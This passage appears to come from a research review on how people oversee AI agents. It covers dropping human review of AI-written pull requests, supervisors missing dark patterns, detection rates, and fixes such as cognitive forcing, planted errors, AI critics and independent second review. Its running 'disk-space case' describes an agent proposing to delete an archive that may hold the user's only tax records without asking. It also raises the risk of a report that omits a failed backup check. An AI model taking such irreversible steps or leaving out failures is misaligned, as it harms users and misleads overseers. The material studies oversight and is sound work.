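*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Monthly pull requests per active developer** | 21.2 | 44.3 |
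| **Share that a person reviewed** | 89% | 68% |
| **Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **Share that an AI tool reviewed** | about 19% | about 84% |
| **Share merged** | 91% | 85% |

The company's pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have given little of it to the extra code. A reviewer can read code carefully and approve it without comment, but it is hard to believe that this happened with all the additional approvals.

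Even so, the share of reverts (pull requests that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

It is tempting to conclude that the lost human review had not been catching much. But the revert rate depends on three things:

**revert rate = share of changes with a defect × share of those defects that review misses × share of missed defects that someone later reverts**

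He and colleagues could observe only the result. With invented numbers, very different situations produce the same rate:

| | Changes with a defect | Defects that review misses | Missed defects later reverted | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 6% | 30% | 25% | 0.45% |
| **Review misses twice as many, but the code is better** | 3% | 60% | 25% | 0.45% |
| **Review misses twice as many, and people notice fewer afterwards** | 6% | 60% | 12.5% | 0.45% |

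The company would be content with the middle row and alarmed by the bottom one, but it can't tell from the revert rate which row it is in. The bottom row is plausible because people who haven't read the code are probably slower to notice errors in it. Developers may also fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and some defects take longer than two weeks to cause trouble.

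The flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden surge in obvious, serious errors, which is how He and colleagues interpret it. They don't claim that quality held up in other respects. Even at a steady rate, more code means more reverts. In their fitted model, reverts per developer increased about 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, since a lenient reviewer merges more. It fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad code, or developers may have abandoned more of their own attempts once attempts took less effort.

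Public projects show a similar shift towards automated review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% had reviews only from AI agents and 10% only from people. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a project's owner can read and merge a change without leaving a review.

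The difference between agents' and human authors' pull requests is smaller than these figures suggest. Going by the counts, in projects that had both, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. The comments people wrote differed more, with about 26% of those on agents' pull requests being commands to an agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with 2% on human authors' pull requests. People who give an agent commands are involved in the work, but they may not be judging it.

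When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. In these conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end, but needed no more rounds. Reviewers may have been more careful, or the code may have been harder to understand.

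*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) argues that merge outcomes alone are not enough to understand how agents' code is reviewed, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that repository studies offer little insight into how individual reviewers reach their judgements. Both points also apply to studying whether reviewers catch errors. Calculating the share they catch requires knowing how many errors there were, and in ordinary projects nobody knows that.

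### Supervising agents outside programming

Researchers have run fewer controlled experiments on other kinds of work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied how agents that operate ordinary screens by clicking and typing, and the people who supervise them, deal with dark patterns. These are designs, such as harmful default settings or trick questions, that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make.

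People who supervised an agent avoided more dark patterns than people who did the tasks alone, but they noticed fewer of them. Their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and much of the time they accepted its choices without further thought. The agents often avoided a dark pattern only because the shortest route to the goal bypassed it.

It would be risky to judge how well people supervise from outcomes alone. The outcomes here suggest that supervision worked well, but these supervisors were often safe because the agent didn't run into the trap, not because they had seen it. When the shortest route on a screen leads through the trap, a supervisor who follows the agent's path would find it hard to notice the trap.

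### Why there is no single detection rate

The published rates vary widely. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects, the programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions, and people checking a web agent caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Anthropic's testers refused 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, and a smaller share later on.

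These percentages measure different things. A person can reject an incorrect assertion by guessing, but can't fix a refund calculation that way. Even within the silent-defect experiment, the rate depends on what counts as catching an error. Participants recognised or resolved the defect in 32 of 71 tasks (45%), but resolved it in only 28.

The detection rate for human reviewers depends on the mix of errors the agent makes at least as much as on the definition. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's errors were as easy to find as the ignored refunds and one in ten as hard as the merged class times. Reviewers like these participants would catch about 68% of them. If the proportions were reversed, they would catch about 15%.

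The mix of visible and silent errors is likely to change as agents improve. An agent that runs its own tests will correct many visible failures before a person sees them, so a larger share of the errors that reach a reviewer will be silent. Reviewers could then catch a smaller share of errors than they do now, even as the total falls. They would also see fewer of the visible failures that might prompt a closer look.

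The experiments agree more closely that people let a large share of errors through even with the requirements, the code or the full trace in front of them, as in the cockpit and radiology experiments. Lost context therefore can't fully explain the errors that reviewers miss.

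## What helps reviewers find more errors?

Besides better handover reports, reviewers can benefit from measures that make them think before answering, keep them alert, or help them search for errors. Most tests of these measures involved tasks other than supervising agents, and the gains were often small or did not appear in later studies.

### Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people must think about a decision before accepting its advice. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

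The ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, while the forcing designs required people to decide before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI when it was wrong** | – | 64% | 48% |

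When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost with the ordinary designs. People using the forcing designs still did much worse than people with no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

People found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they trusted or liked the system more. A company that chooses its approval screen by user ratings could therefore end up with one that leads reviewers to catch fewer errors.

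Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three ways of forcing people to think failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), making people write their own response before seeing the AI's did not offset the harm from the AI's false statements. People also relied on the AI more when they no longer had to write first, possibly to save effort after a tiring step. If so, forcing people to think about dangerous actions could make them less careful with other actions.

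*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's estimates from the start, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

The radiologists who diagnosed first were less influenced by the AI but no more accurate overall (90%, compared with 91%). The AI was right 94% of the time, so agreeing with it less often meant rejecting some correct advice. These radiologists also rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 judgements and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. Asking people for a judgement first protects them from bad advice partly by making them less responsive to all advice.

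### Asking the reviewer to show what they have understood

In I-PASS, the receiver restates the main points. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* proposes a more demanding check, in which the people taking over would explain what they are responsible for, apply what they know, locate the experts they may need and name the open questions. The organisation would then fill any gaps the check reveals.

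Like Copilot Studio, the other customer-service products in the paper pass the history to the person but don't show whether they have understood it. Intercom's agent Fin can add an AI-written summary of the conversation, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread.

A reviewer can restate a request without understanding it. In the disk-space case, someone could copy "delete an unused 410 GB archive" from the prompt and repeat the agent's mistake. A question such as "If the online backup holds no copy, what will the user lose?" is harder to answer by copying.

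If the agent writes that question, however, the question will probably be about a risk the agent has already identified. Before every irreversible action, software could instead ask a fixed question, such as which of the user's instructions the action might break, but people may soon answer from habit. *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, which does not test the proposal, adds that the checks take time, that a successful restatement doesn't prove full understanding, and that records of people's competence can become intrusive.

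Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested something close to it. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, participants did one of four things:

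- pressed "proceed", with no question to answer;
- identified an assumption behind at least one step of the plan;
- considered what would happen if the most important step failed or changed;
- answered both questions.

The researchers then checked whether participants' written feedback correctly identified the error or correctly said there was none. Participants who were asked about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, and those who were asked "what if" gave the least accurate. Participants still rated the "what if" question as more helpful.

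Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance. But its advantage was statistically significant only over the "what if" question, not over asking no question. In their model that adjusts for differences between tasks and people, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question were less than half the odds with no question (odds ratio 0.45).

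That model also implies that people were more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, but the raw results show the opposite. The analysis may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, which would explain both reversals and mean that the question about assumptions did help. The published study doesn't settle whether the question helped.

### Planting known errors

Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that no target was there. Someone reviewing an agent that is right 98% of the time may behave the same way.

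Many airports use threat image projection, which adds stored images of weapons or bombs to X-rays of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this measures screeners' performance and gives them feedback they would otherwise lack because real threats are so rare. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

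*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among 24 similar shapes, and each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 displays that always contained a target, and showed students where it was after they answered. The share of targets found in the ordinary displays rose from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms.

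Eye tracking showed that the students looked at about as many shapes as before, but looked first at those resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often. In another experiment, planting only one letter did not help students find the other.

The planted errors therefore have to resemble the errors reviewers most need to catch. Anthropic's planted commands, described earlier, were plainly dangerous. Regular tests with such commands might make reviewers better at spotting dangerous commands, but not at noticing a failed backup search or a forgotten instruction.

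Planted errors can also be used to estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, a figure that ordinary projects lack. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors and also finds six real ones. If the real errors are equally hard to find, the reviewer catches about 60% of them, so there were about ten and about four got through. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would mean there were between about eight and 15 real errors. If the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones, this method will overestimate the catch rate and underestimate how many real errors got through.

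The main drawback is the extra review time. In one of Becker's experiments, the planted displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% with an agent that is wrong in 2% of its requests, a company would have to add about 31 planted requests to every 100 real ones. At two minutes each, the planted requests would take an extra hour to review. A smaller number might be enough, since students found one letter slightly more often even when it appeared in only ten of the 50 planted displays.

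The software also has to block a planted action if the reviewer approves it. A reviewer who knows about the tests may mistake a real danger for another test.

### Adding an AI critic

A second AI system can point out errors in the agent's work to the reviewer. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which also planted errors in papers, the best model found 71.6% of the errors and all the models together found 83.3%.

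Several critics find more errors than one because they miss different things, but some errors can escape them all. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where the researcher had deleted information from the paper. The most dangerous error in the disk-space case could also be an omission, such as a report that never mentions the failed sign-in to the online backup.

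Critics also lack knowledge that only the user has. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system in which AI critics check an agent's code, charts and final output. Of the 392 sessions that needed correction, the critics resolved the problem in 351, and in the other 41 it reached the user. Many of those 41 involved ambiguous requirements or intentions the user had not stated. This suggests having critics look for technical mistakes while the user checks whether the result is what they wanted. The count cannot include errors that neither the critics nor the user noticed.

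False alarms are the main drawback, and these studies provide little data on them. Litvak did not measure them, and the records behind *Team of Rivals* were not enough to determine how often critics had objected to correct work. *ACT as Human* (2025) reports figures for a different task, in which AI critics picked out image and text labels for a person to recheck. The critics wrongly flagged about 5% to 15% of the whole dataset.

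Even a false-alarm rate in that range can produce more false alarms than correct ones when errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 are wrong. A critic that catches 70% of the errors and flags 10% of the good requests would raise 14 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only one alarm in eight would be right. More critics would catch more errors but probably also raise more false alarms. Reviewers could then start to dismiss the critic's warnings the way they dismiss approval prompts.

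Some reviewers may trust an AI critic too much. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings with an AI's help. The AI often improved their results when they used it as a quality check after their own scoring, but some relied on it too heavily and accepted its false positives.

A critic that flags nothing can also mislead reviewers, just as missing AI marks seem to have misled the breast screening readers described earlier. It would help if the critic listed what it checked and what it could not check. The detection figures above measure what critics find, not whether reviewers then make better decisions.

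### Involving the person during the run

The reviewer in the disk-space case needs a long report partly because the agent asked no questions for three hours. If it had asked at five past nine which folders held the tax records, the user could probably have answered in seconds, while the instruction was still fresh. The agent might then not have proposed deleting the archive.

An agent's question to the user is most useful when the agent is about to rely on something only the user knows, or to make a choice that many later steps depend on. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were better able to check and steer the results of an AI's data analysis when they could edit its subgoals and assumptions. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the operators who kept part of the decision-making lost less situation awareness than those who left everything to the system.

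*Understanding-First AI Engineering* suggests a checkpoint before the next decision that needs the person's understanding. At the checkpoint, the person would reason about a possible change to the current version while the agent continues with unrelated work. In the disk-space case, the agent could clear temporary files while it waits for the person's answer about the tax records.

However, each question interrupts the user. Asking a few questions at the start disrupts the user less than spreading the same number over an afternoon, but some questions may not become apparent until the agent has started work.

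Involving reviewers early can also make them less critical of the final result. *Who Goes First?* cites research showing that people find it hard to reverse their own decisions, partly because of the effort they have already put in. A user who agreed early on that old folders were the best place to look may be less inclined to question the archive later.

### The case for a reviewer without the agent's account

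The same concern applies to detailed handovers. A report that explains why the agent thinks the archive is unused gives the reviewer context, but also a line of reasoning to follow. Someone who hasn't watched the run or read the agent's argument might ask a more basic question, such as why anyone would judge an archive by when people last opened it.

Breast screening provides a large test of whether independent review helps, because two readers often examine the same mammograms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1,119,191 women from 43 centres in England. Some second readers could see the first reader's decision and others could not. When the first reader had recalled a woman for further tests, second readers who could see that decision were more likely to recall her too than those who could not.

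In cancer screening, hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader reduced unnecessary recalls more clearly than it improved detection. It reduced recalls overall (odds ratio 0.92, 95% interval 0.86 to 0.99), and 22.1% of the women recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% when the decision was visible. The number of cancers found did not clearly change (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.97 to 1.09).

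An independent second reader can find cancers that the first one missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. This raised the number of cancers found by 13%, but required a second reading for everyone and further tests for about 530 women who did not have cancer. The study had no group in which the second reader saw the first one's decision, so it cannot be used to tell whether hiding the decision helped.

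*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgement, using more than 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. In the usual procedure, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the other, the person and the AI judge separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The second procedure was right more often in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

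However, separate judgements were worse than advice for catching the AI's errors. Accuracy with separate judgements was 10.4 points higher than with advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. When wrong advice conflicted with people's own correct answer, they kept their answer 80% of the time. With separate judgements, the second person rejected the AI's error in only 47% of such disagreements, probably because people and AI often find the same cases difficult.

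The AI was right in 77% of cases, so for every 100 decisions, separate judgement gained roughly eight right answers when the AI was right and lost about three when it was wrong. The usual procedure is better if accepting an AI's error does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. Deleting the only copy of the tax records is far worse than keeping an unneeded folder for another day, so the overall gain is a poor reason to use separate judgement for deletions. Separate judgement also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

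The independent judges in all these studies had the material they needed, such as the mammogram, photograph or video, and lacked only the other judge's opinion. The studies therefore support hiding the agent's conclusion at first, but not hiding the user's instruction or the failed backup search.

### Evidence first, the agent's argument afterwards

A handover could therefore have two stages. The reviewer would first see the goal, the current state and the evidence, and give a provisional answer. They would then see the agent's argument and could change their answer.

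In the disk-space case, the first screen would show the user's instruction, the free space, the proposed command, the file dates and the results of the backup search. The second screen would add the agent's claim that nobody needs the folder. A reviewer who has already noticed that the agent never looked inside the files would have a specific reason to doubt that claim.

The first screen should also let the reviewer answer "I don't have enough information", which is probably the right answer here. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to withhold judgement when they had an AI's advice, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them more willing to do so, but still less willing than people without advice.

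No published study appears to have tested this order on an agent's handover. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes a similar idea, in which people receive explanatory information before the recommendation, but notes that this information usually still explains the machine's decision. The closest test was with the veterinary radiologists, who saw the X-ray before the AI's estimates. They were less influenced by the AI but not more accurate.

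The separation would also be less complete than in radiology, because a request to delete the archive already reveals what the agent proposes to do. The agent also chose which evidence to collect, and it partly framed the question by checking the file dates instead of the contents. Having software copy the instructions and results directly from the log reduces this influence, but it can't supply evidence the agent never looked for.

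Two stages take longer than one, and the radiologists' reluctance to revise suggests that some reviewers would stick with a mistaken refusal even after reading a good argument. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a deletion that nobody can undo, because the agent can look elsewhere or ask again after a refusal. For routine edits, the second stage would mostly add an extra click.
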